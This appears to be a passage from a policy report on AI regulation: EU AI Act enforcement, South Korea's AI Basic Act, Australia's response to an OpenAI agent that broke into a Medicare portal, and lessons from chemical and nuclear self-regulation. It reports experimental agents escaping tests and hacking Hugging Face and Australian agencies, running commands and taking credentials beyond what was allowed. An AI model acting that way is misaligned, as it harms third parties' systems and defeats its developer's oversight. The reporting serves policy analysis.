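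The duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). The Commission can also fine a developer or restrict a model's access to the market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026).

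The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes the Office's earlier supervision as very cooperative. Mätzler takes the requests as a sign that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready and to have either signed the code or found another way to comply.

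Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Companies scored worst on similar questions in the White House study, but these came from a regulator, and the law requires companies to answer them.

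Virkkunen did not name the companies. Some developers received no request because they had already been in close contact with the Commission. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to answer. It can then use its stronger powers and, as a last resort, fine the company for breaching the Act itself. This escalation resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. When X did not answer Japanese officials' questions about Grok, the officials could only ask again.

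The requests came soon after several security incidents at AI companies. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But according to a Euractiv headline, OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the Act. Both accounts may be true if the notification came after the post.

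By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the EU AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is testing it. The Paris Call has no legal force but explicitly covers training and internal use, so on this point the companies may have promised more than the law clearly requires.

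In November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The AI Office has limited means of checking the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), far fewer than UK AISI, which has no enforcement powers. In an open letter, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves. They called on the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, such as those about computing power and test results.

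Martino Lena points out that developers still partly decide what "safe" means, which test is conclusive and when to stop testing, and that they do not have to explain those decisions. An official with full access to a developer's test results could confirm that every test was run and still not know why the developer thought they were enough. Lena proposes a public list of such choices, which companies would have to disclose but could still make as they liked.

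### Whether the law changed what companies did

The best evidence so far concerns training data. The EU AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce this duty. Many developers published very little or nothing in that time, according to Euractiv. In August 2026 the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright. It chose companies that had not published the required form or had not answered its informal questions.

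This counts against the view of Japan's expert panels that merely writing a duty into a statute disciplines companies to some extent. The EU's duty was far more specific than Article 7 of Japan's Act, and companies knew that fines would follow within a year, but many still did not comply. Some may not have been late, however, because the EU's Act gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models already on sale in August 2025. If most of the 30 publish proper summaries in the coming months, that will be good evidence that the power to fine made them comply.

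Two days before enforcement began, Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that OpenAI had explained how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code. The timing suggests that the law prompted the explanation, but a company can describe its existing practices in a new code's terms without changing them.

The Hugging Face hack happened even though OpenAI had signed a commitment and was under a legal duty, so the two together do not always prevent serious failures. The law may still have an effect, since the Commission could not yet enforce the duty in July and nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without it. A fairer test is whether companies report incidents sooner and more fully than they did before August 2026.

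Two existing studies could serve as baselines for a better comparison. Wang and colleagues scored companies on what they had published by the end of 2024, before the EU's duties began. SaferAI assessed the frameworks in late 2025, when the duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them. If both teams repeated their work in 2027 with the same criteria, they could see whether disclosure and framework quality had improved, and whether signatories of the code had improved more than Meta.

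Even then, the effect of the EU's law would be hard to separate from other causes. California's law on frontier models also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and the incidents of 2026 gave every company a reason to tighten its security. The companies that signed the code may also have been more careful to begin with.

It is too early to tell. The Commission has had its powers for four months, and in late November it was still gathering information about the incidents. Its detailed procedure for fines was still a draft in October, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). Under that draft, the Commission would normally have five years to impose a fine. Certain steps in an investigation would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, and a developer could release many generations of models in that time.

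## South Korea and Australia: legal duties delayed and legal duties dropped

South Korea, like the EU, gave AI companies legal duties before it was willing to fine them for breaches. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the science ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Australia proposed binding duties in 2024 and dropped them in December 2025. Six months later an OpenAI agent broke into a government health portal, and by November 2026 Australian ministers were promising a regulator that could penalise AI developers.

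### South Korea's AI Basic Act

Like Japan's AI Promotion Act, the Korean Act is largely about promotion. The science ministry must draw up a national AI plan every three years, and the government can support research, training data, AI data centres and small companies that want to use AI. But the Act also contains duties that are specific enough for a company to breach:

- Generative AI. Companies must tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI, and must label what it produces. Realistic fakes need a label that viewers can easily notice.
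- High-impact AI. This means AI that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights in fields such as health care, energy, transport, hiring and lending. Companies must manage its risks, explain its results as far as the technology allows, have a person supervise it and keep records.
- Very large models. Developers of certain models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, monitor safety incidents and send the ministry the results.
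- Foreign companies. Those with large sales or many users in South Korea must appoint a local representative if they have no office there.

A Korean company that sells software for ranking job applicants therefore has to plan for what could go wrong and make sure a person supervises the rankings. Japan's AI Guidelines for Business contain similar advice for companies selling such software, but it is not legally binding.

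The duty for very large models has had little effect so far. It applies only to models that meet a compute threshold and further conditions about their technology and risks, and the ministry said when the Act took effect that no existing model met them all. Later models may not either, since some frontier models now use less compute than the threshold. The Act therefore applies more reliably to a small company's hiring tool than to a frontier model.

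The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which could hurt a start-up but would be negligible for OpenAI or Google. The ministry can impose it directly on a company that fails to tell users about its AI or to appoint a representative. For most other breaches, the ministry must first order the company to correct the problem, and can fine it only if it disobeys the order. Japan's working group proposed much the same sequence in November.

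### A year of advice instead of fines

During the grace period, the ministry planned to investigate companies only in exceptional cases, such as a death or a serious violation of human rights. It opened a help desk where companies could ask what the Act required.

This resembles the persuasion at the base of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, but their regulator escalates when a company stops cooperating. In South Korea, the start of fines depends on the date and not on a company's conduct, so a company that ignored the Act all year faced no more risk of a fine than one that worked hard to comply.

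The Startup Alliance, which supports new Korean companies, surveyed 101 AI start-ups in late 2025 and found that only 2 per cent had a plan for complying. Larger companies did more. Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app, changed its terms of service to say that some features ran on AI and that it would label AI-made results. Notices and labels are the easiest duties to check, because anyone using a chatbot can see whether it has them. Risk plans are internal, and officials had little occasion to ask for them while investigations were mostly on hold.

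Start-ups complained that the Act was vague about which products counted as high-impact, and asked why Korean companies had to go first. Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers, thought the Act did too little to protect the public. It pointed out that the "users" the Act protects are often the hospitals, banks and public bodies that deploy AI. In the hiring example, the user is the employer, and a rejected applicant has little more than a general principle that people affected by AI should be able to get an explanation.

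### The amendment bills of summer 2026

Lawmakers began trying to amend the Act before the ministry had fined anyone. They introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Some of the main proposals would tighten the Act's requirements, and others would loosen them.

| Subject | What the bill would do | Effect |
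|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | Let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety | Tighter |
| AI agents | Make companies set an agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems | Tighter |
| Public bodies | Require a security review before a public body uses AI, along with access controls and protection against data leaks | Tighter |
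| Workers | Treat AI that assigns jobs and tasks or manages staff as high-impact | Tighter |
| Children | Add children and teenagers to the vulnerable groups that AI policy must protect | Tighter |
| Training data | State that companies can use non-personal data to train AI | Looser |
| Simple editing | Exempt uses such as colour correction and background generation from labelling | Looser |
| Who labels | Have developers add a machine-readable mark and service providers add a label people can see | Clearer |

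The bill on dangerous models came from the conservative People Power Party. Its sponsors argued that the Act has only general rules on high-impact AI and no separate system for managing high-risk models. If the state could designate a model because of what it might do, the rules would cover a dangerous model even if it took little compute to train. The bill on agents came from the Democratic Party, so there is interest in tighter rules in both parties.

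In early August, two of the nine bills were open for public comment and the other seven were in committee. The bills probably made the grace period less useful as preparation for enforcement. For example, a photo-editing company that expected an exemption had good reason to delay building a labelling system.

### Australia's mandatory guardrails

In September 2024, Australia's industry department proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. Companies would have had to manage risks, test their systems, keep people in control, tell people when AI affected them and let them challenge the result. The proposal also covered general-purpose models, since nobody can foresee all their uses. At the same time, the department published a voluntary standard with nearly the same content. It asked whether the mandatory guardrails should go into existing laws, a framework law or a new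 AI Act.

The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended in August 2025 that ministers pause the plan until they had checked existing laws for gaps, because it worried that AI-specific rules would limit the technology's economic benefits. The National AI Plan of December 2025 left out the guardrails. It relied instead on existing consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws to deal with harm, and on a new AI Safety Institute to monitor for risks those laws missed.

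The Australian Government repeated this position in April 2026 in its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence Government response* (2026), where it described the country's legal framework as "robust" and promised to keep reviewing and adapting it. Thierer makes the same argument. The argument is weakest for frontier models, especially those their developers have never released.

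Ministers returned to legislation in July, before they knew about the breach. Gupta (2026) reported in *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules* that the government had set up an Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department and expected to legislate a set of AI standards early in 2027. The standards dealt mainly with the electricity and water that large data centres use, and with artists' control over whether companies train AI on their work. The government promised to announce its priorities for consumer safety later. The breach later added frontier safety to what the planned law would cover.

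### How an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare portal

On 25 June 2026, Korean lawmakers introduced their bill on AI agents' permissions. Six days earlier in Australia, an OpenAI agent had gone far beyond what its developer allowed, though OpenAI apparently did not yet know.

OpenAI trains its models to find and interpret public information by giving them research questions. One question was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria, according to a company statement reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). The model given this question was experimental, for internal use only, and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

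The model had trouble finding the answer. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency, then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The break-in happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in Parliament. It was still 18 June in the United States, and some reports give that date.

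The agent had found that it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the site's public interface, without an account or password. It ran commands, read internal files and source code, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI says the agent was looking for the spending figure throughout.

OpenAI later found that its models had also approached the systems of three other public bodies. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the date the company told each body.

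| Public body | What OpenAI says its models did | Date told |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia, which runs Medicare | Ran commands; took internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics; wrote files | 10 September |
| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics and settings | 10 September |
| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Retrieved settings, logs and other technical data through a public crime map | 18 September |
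| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded data that appears to have been public; failed to get past access controls | 24 September |

OpenAI found no evidence that its models had accessed anyone's medical or crime records. Services Australia's security staff confirmed the flaw in the portal, but most of the detail about what the agent did comes from OpenAI.

### When OpenAI knew, and whom it told

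OpenAI's first notice reached Services Australia 83 days after the Medicare breach. The company seems not to have known about the breach for up to 54 of those days. It found the breach in a review of billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, which it began after another of its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August.

OpenAI knew about the incident for at least another 29 days without telling the Australian government. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that quotes the company's statement, OpenAI said it wanted to finish its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed account. It accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. No published document shows another motive, though a company in this position has an interest in delaying bad news.

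The notice was a short email, sent at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September to an inbox for public reports of security flaws. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. OpenAI had better contacts. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, in September.

The government was also slow. Services Australia took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after OpenAI emailed. OpenAI had offered a briefing in that email, but Bot Mutiny, citing the *Guardian*, reports that Services Australia first contacted the company for details on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach that week.

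The email was also wrong, or at least incomplete. In it, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI said in its statement that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things. An agency that relied on the email might have seen no need to change its passwords.

OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, when the company conceded that it had handled the incident badly, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reported. By then, OpenAI had added network restrictions for its research models and expanded its monitoring of them.

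### The existing duties

Australia's existing laws on reporting cyber incidents mostly put the duty on the organisation that suffers the incident. Under privacy law, an organisation that holds personal information must report a breach likely to cause serious harm. Operators of critical infrastructure must report serious cyber incidents within 12 hours of becoming aware of them. Neither law was written for a developer whose software breaks into someone else's system. If no personal records were accessed, the privacy duty probably did not apply to Services Australia either.

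Criminal law was also a poor fit, because Australia's hacking offences generally depend on what a person intended and knew. OpenAI says it neither authorised nor intended the access, and a prosecutor would have to show otherwise or find another basis for holding the company responsible.

In September the government was still considering a law enforcement response, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Several Australian AI experts called for a prosecution. When a journalist asked Albanese in November whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. It remains unsettled whether OpenAI committed an offence, but the government evidently saw a gap in the criminal law, because it accepted a recommendation to consider changing it.

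### What the government has proposed

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a review of the incident. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but called the company's conduct since then constructive. It also criticised the government's procedures, which officials had designed for malicious attacks. Because staff were unsure whether this incident was something new, they did not consider its wider importance early enough.

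PM&C still wanted "constructive cooperation underpinned by requirements for prompt and detailed information sharing", arguing that developers know most about their own models. It suggested that the government and AI companies exchange staff, and that Australia encourage frontier developers to do research there, partly to gain more leverage over them.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a new AI safety regulator. Frontier developers would have to secure their models during development and after release, publish safety frameworks and allow independent evaluations, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The AI Safety Institute would carry out assessments. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the regulator could penalise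 companies that breached their safety duties, refused independent checks or failed to report cyber incidents "rapidly".

Ministers went further on reporting than the review, which had recommended only that the government "consider" a mandatory duty with a deadline. They have not defined "rapidly" or said how large the penalties would be. The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm, if harm results. This would avoid the problem of intent, since a prosecutor would need to examine the company's precautions instead of what its staff knew about one agent's actions.

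The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people capable of testing the models and investigating incidents. The same shortage could make the government dependent on companies' advice. OpenAI is funding security work in Australia and setting up a taskforce of local experts, who are not its employees, to propose by the end of the year better rules for reporting such incidents. PM&C recommended that the government engage with the taskforce. Its members may know the subject well, but OpenAI, which reported an incident late, is choosing who will advise on how quickly companies should report.

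### What a reporting duty would have changed

A duty to report the break-in once OpenAI knew of it could have shortened the 29 days that then passed before Services Australia heard. If the law had allowed 72 hours from 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. With a 15-day limit, it would have heard two weeks earlier than it did. No reporting duty could have prevented the break-in or shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded it.

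The flaw in the portal was still there when Services Australia confirmed it on 15 September. With a 72-hour limit and the same five days for checking, the agency would have confirmed it around 20 August, leaving other attackers almost four weeks less to find and use it. There is no public evidence that anyone else did, so earlier confirmation would have reduced the risk of further attacks rather than prevented a known one.

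The wording of the duty would matter as much as the deadline. California's law on frontier models requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but its definition mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a break-in with minor effects would probably not qualify. South Korea's Act requires developers of very large models to monitor and respond to safety incidents, but sets no deadline for reporting individual incidents. A law that covered only products on the Australian market would not have applied to this model, because OpenAI never sold it there. PM&C's wording, which includes "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", is broad enough to cover the Medicare case.

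OpenAI changed its account of the credentials, which supports requiring developers to send a quick warning and then a fuller report that corrects it. OpenAI held back its warning to get the details right and still got an important one wrong. If it had sent an early notice marked as provisional, the agency would at least have known not to rely on it. Some of the other delay could have been avoided without a new law. The government could have given developers an emergency contact staffed day and night, and OpenAI could have asked for one.

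A duty with penalties may also lead companies to search less for incidents, because they fear punishment for what they find. OpenAI found the breach by searching old records without being required to. Lighter treatment for companies that promptly report their own incidents would reduce this risk. But if the reporting deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, a developer that never reviews its agents' activity has nothing to report. Australia's planned duty to secure models during development would therefore also have to require developers to monitor what their agents do.

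## Objections to light-touch coordination, and evidence from other industries

Australia's ministers turned to penalties after one badly handled incident, but the main objections to light-touch coordination don't depend on any single incident. The most common objection is based on the incentives of competing companies.

### Free riding and the race to the top

A careful company often pays for safety that also benefits its rivals. Suppose five developers share a reputation, because a disaster at any of them would bring strict laws and lost customers for all. Each can spend 100 million yen on safety, and that spending is worth 40 million yen to each of the five. If they all spend, each gains a net 100 million yen, but a company that spends nothing while the other four spend gains 160 million.

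Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, observes that companies can enjoy many of an association's benefits, such as its lobbying, without joining. Economists call this free riding. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses the related problems of adverse selection, in which poor performers join a voluntary scheme to disguise their record, and moral hazard, in which members join and then do little of the work.

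In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that competition can also make companies more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always take much more interest in the practice.

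Recruits can only reward practices they know about, and Amodei's company, Anthropic, profits from its reputation for safety. Amodei does not rely on imitation alone, since the same essay proposes a law with risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators working inside each company, and speed limits on AI development. Two months earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators and called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers.

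### What a fine changes in one company's decision

A hypothetical developer could spend 300 million yen a year on monitoring its AI agents properly. If it does not, there is a 20 per cent chance each year that someone finds out, and it would then lose business worth 1 billion yen. Let *C* be the cost of the monitoring, *p* the chance of detection, *F* the fine and *R* the loss from a damaged reputation. A company that cares only about money will pay for the monitoring when

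*C* ≤ *p* × (*F* + *R*).

The table gives the expected loss from skipping the monitoring (the right-hand side) for four fines. One is 100 million yen, which Faisal reported as the maximum in Japan's planned amendment. The largest is 3 per cent of the company's turnover, which in this example is 100 billion yen.

| Fine | Expected loss if the chance of detection is 20% | Expected loss if it is 50% |
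|---|---|---|
| None | 200 million yen | 500 million yen |
| 100 million yen | 220 million yen | 550 million yen |
| 500 million yen | 300 million yen | 750 million yen |
| 3 billion yen | 800 million yen | 2 billion yen |

With a 20 per cent chance of detection, monitoring saves the company money only if the fine is above 500 million yen. Japan's reported fine of 100 million yen would still leave the company 80 million yen better off without monitoring, and would change the decision only for a measure costing between 200 and 220 million yen. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, the company would pay for monitoring even if there were no fine. For a company like this one, officials would therefore achieve more by checking more often than by adding the fine.

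The reported fine may matter even less than the table suggests, because the Japanese plan would probably let a company wait until officials object and then avoid a penalty by buying the monitoring. If nobody publicises the case, the expected cost of waiting is 20 per cent of 300 million yen, or 60 million, and a larger fine would not change that figure.

The formula leaves out harm to outsiders. Suppose that unmonitored agents have a 1 per cent chance each year of causing outsiders 100 billion yen of damage. The expected damage is 1 billion yen a year, more than three times the cost of monitoring, but the company counts only the part it expects to pay in compensation. The formula also leaves out managers' fear of prison, the company's own losses that monitoring would prevent, and the willingness of some managers to obey the law because it is the law, which Braithwaite and colleagues found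 in their fieldwork. The last three omissions make compliance more likely than the table implies. Nobody knows the chance of detection at a frontier developer, and a company that underestimates it will spend too little.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The American chemical industry tried to solve its free-riding problem without fines. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, had damaged the reputation of every chemical company. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required all of its roughly 180 member companies to follow it.

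The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could technically do so by using less office paper. Each company graded itself every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so for breaking the codes.

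King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of those companies took part in the programme. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with those expected from a facility of its size in the same line of business.

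Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. After 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members, relative to others in their sector. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant, but that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme did not speed up members' progress, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

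The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Non-members improved faster after 1990, while members improved at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully at first, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The study did not measure other goals of the codes, such as preparing for accidents.

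In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded that a new management system had replaced the programme's old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party checks. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. Outsiders can apparently help improve a voluntary scheme if they have the data to find its failures.

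### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

American nuclear companies set up a stricter system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Industry leaders formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in less than six months, according to Wallace's *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (2011). INPO evaluates plants, trains staff, analyses events and helps plants that have problems. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* notes that the utilities incorporated it before President Carter's commission on the accident published its final report. The utilities had good reason to expect stricter regulation if they did nothing.

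The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in detail and judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox, who relay this finding, compare INPO with Responsible Care and point to three advantages. INPO had fewer members. Government regulation limited economic competition between utilities, so a plant that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers to a careless rival. And the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses plants, backed INPO. INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a member, and the NRC ordered a shutdown in one case.

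Insurance gave nuclear plants another reason to cooperate. The blogger Devanney, a critic of the NRC, explains that under the federal Price-Anderson Act the plants in effect insured one another, so an accident at one could cost all the others money. A plant outside INPO would also have found it almost impossible to buy insurance. INPO sent experienced plant operators to inspect every plant in the country, and Devanney thinks they knew far better than the NRC's staff where to look.

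In terms of the formula, INPO raised both the chance of detection and the penalty for being caught, while Responsible Care did little to raise either. This explanation is persuasive, but the evidence for INPO's success is weaker than the evidence for Responsible Care's failure. INPO covered every American nuclear plant, so there were no non-members to compare with members. The NRC also says that it improved its own oversight after the accident, which may explain part of any gain in safety.

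Some critics doubted that oversight had improved much. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) accused the NRC of a "pro-industry tilt" and reported that some high-priority safety issues had remained open for nearly 20 years.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission considered recommending a similar body for the oil industry. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted any such body to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

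### Which industry AI resembles

Frontier AI has something in common with both industries.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI in most countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 180 companies | The owners of every US nuclear plant | A small number of leading developers |
| Who checks | Each company checks itself | INPO's inspectors | Mainly the developers, with some outside tests |
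| Sanctions behind the scheme | Expulsion, which the association never used | Shutdown by the NRC; loss of insurance | Few, except in the EU |
| Competition between members | Ordinary | Limited by regulation | Intense |

Frontier AI developers should find it easier to cooperate than chemical companies did, because there are few of them. The developers also share a reputation to some extent. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the break-in at Hugging Face had been its own.

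But AI developers compete far harder than the utilities did, and a developer that delays a model for safety reasons may lose customers within weeks. Most also assess themselves, as the chemical companies did. Outsiders can check even less than they could in the chemical industry, because no AI law requires anything like the yearly emissions reports that King and Lenox used. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

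A government could copy parts of INPO without taking over the inspections. For instance, it could require developers to insure one another against large losses, which would give each a financial reason to monitor the others. It would still need a regulator that can act on what the inspectors find. Unlike an American nuclear plant, which cannot leave the NRC's jurisdiction, an AI developer can serve Japanese or British users from abroad.

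### When rivals agree to be careful

Companies could reduce free riding by agreeing to take the same precautions, but competition law may treat an agreement between rivals as collusion. King and Lenox attribute the chemical industry association's weak control over its members partly to antitrust rules, which restrict how companies can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

AI developers also faced an antitrust lawsuit in September 2026. On the 12th, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay proposing, among other things, that developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed that day. Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, according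 to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The plaintiffs argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, so subscribers would get less for their money. They do not object to companies asking for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law. The plaintiffs will probably have to prove an actual agreement, and friendly replies to an essay are weaker evidence of one than a signed contract or a joint timetable.

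Amodei had expected legal trouble. In his essay he asked the US government to mediate talks between developers, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

Officials were suspicious of the companies' motives. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October the companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat-digging" implies that the companies wanted to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*,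 called the request a ruse.

Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One suggested that the Justice Department use business review letters, in which it tells companies whether it would challenge a plan they have described. The same expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber chose the panel, quoted its members anonymously and did not publish a count of their answers.

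Another contributor doubted that agencies or courts could weigh safety against competition at all, and cited a 1978 Supreme Court case. The Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that it could ban competitive bidding because the practice would endanger the public. An AI developer that defended a joint slowdown by arguing that competition itself is dangerous would face a similar difficulty.

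The antitrust objection depends largely on what the companies agree to do. Two developers can tell each other how an agent escaped from a test and remain free to compete, but if they agree to hold back their next models for six months, customers lose a product they might have bought. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues that companies already have several ways to work together on safety, and more room to do so than one would conclude from the debate (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

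Guidance would make the first kind of cooperation safer. The Justice Department and the FTC were already updating their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). But guidance only tells companies how the agencies will act, and customers could still sue. Having a government convene the talks may not protect an agreement between rivals either. For a joint slowdown, a law requiring the same precautions of every developer would be safer, because each company would be obeying the government and would not need an agreement with its rivals.

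### Regulatory capture

Officials who depend on companies for information and staff may start to see risks as the companies do. This risk is especially high for a coordinating government, because a developer that dislikes its findings can stop cooperating. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet wanted to exchange staff with AI companies. Such exchanges would teach officials a great deal but could make them reluctant to offend a future employer.

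In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a related concern about companies that propose rules for their own industry. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to go public. A slowdown could benefit a company that is already ahead, even if its leaders sincerely fear the technology.

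Amodei's plan for outside evaluators partly answers this, because the evaluators would report incidents and check whether a company keeps its promises. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But those supervisors work for the state, while METR, his example of an evaluator, is a private organisation that needs the developer's permission to enter. An evaluator that depends on a developer for access has reason to avoid upsetting it.

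Defenders of coordination can reply that hard law does not prevent regulatory capture. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could close a nuclear plant, yet critics still accused it of capture. A regulator that grants valuable licences may attract more lobbying than an institute that can only publish advice. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) also benefited from hiring people who had run plants, so a government that refused to employ anyone from the industry might understand too little to ask good questions. Still, the NRC could send inspectors into a plant without the owner's consent, and officials who need a company's consent have fewer ways to discover that they have trusted it too much.

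### Pressure that no court reviews

If a regulator orders a company to change a product, the company can usually challenge the order in court. Advice is much harder to challenge, because officially the company is free to ignore it. Parliament may also never vote on it. Civil society groups worry that companies and officials will make private deals, while businesses worry that guidance will work like a law without the legal protections.

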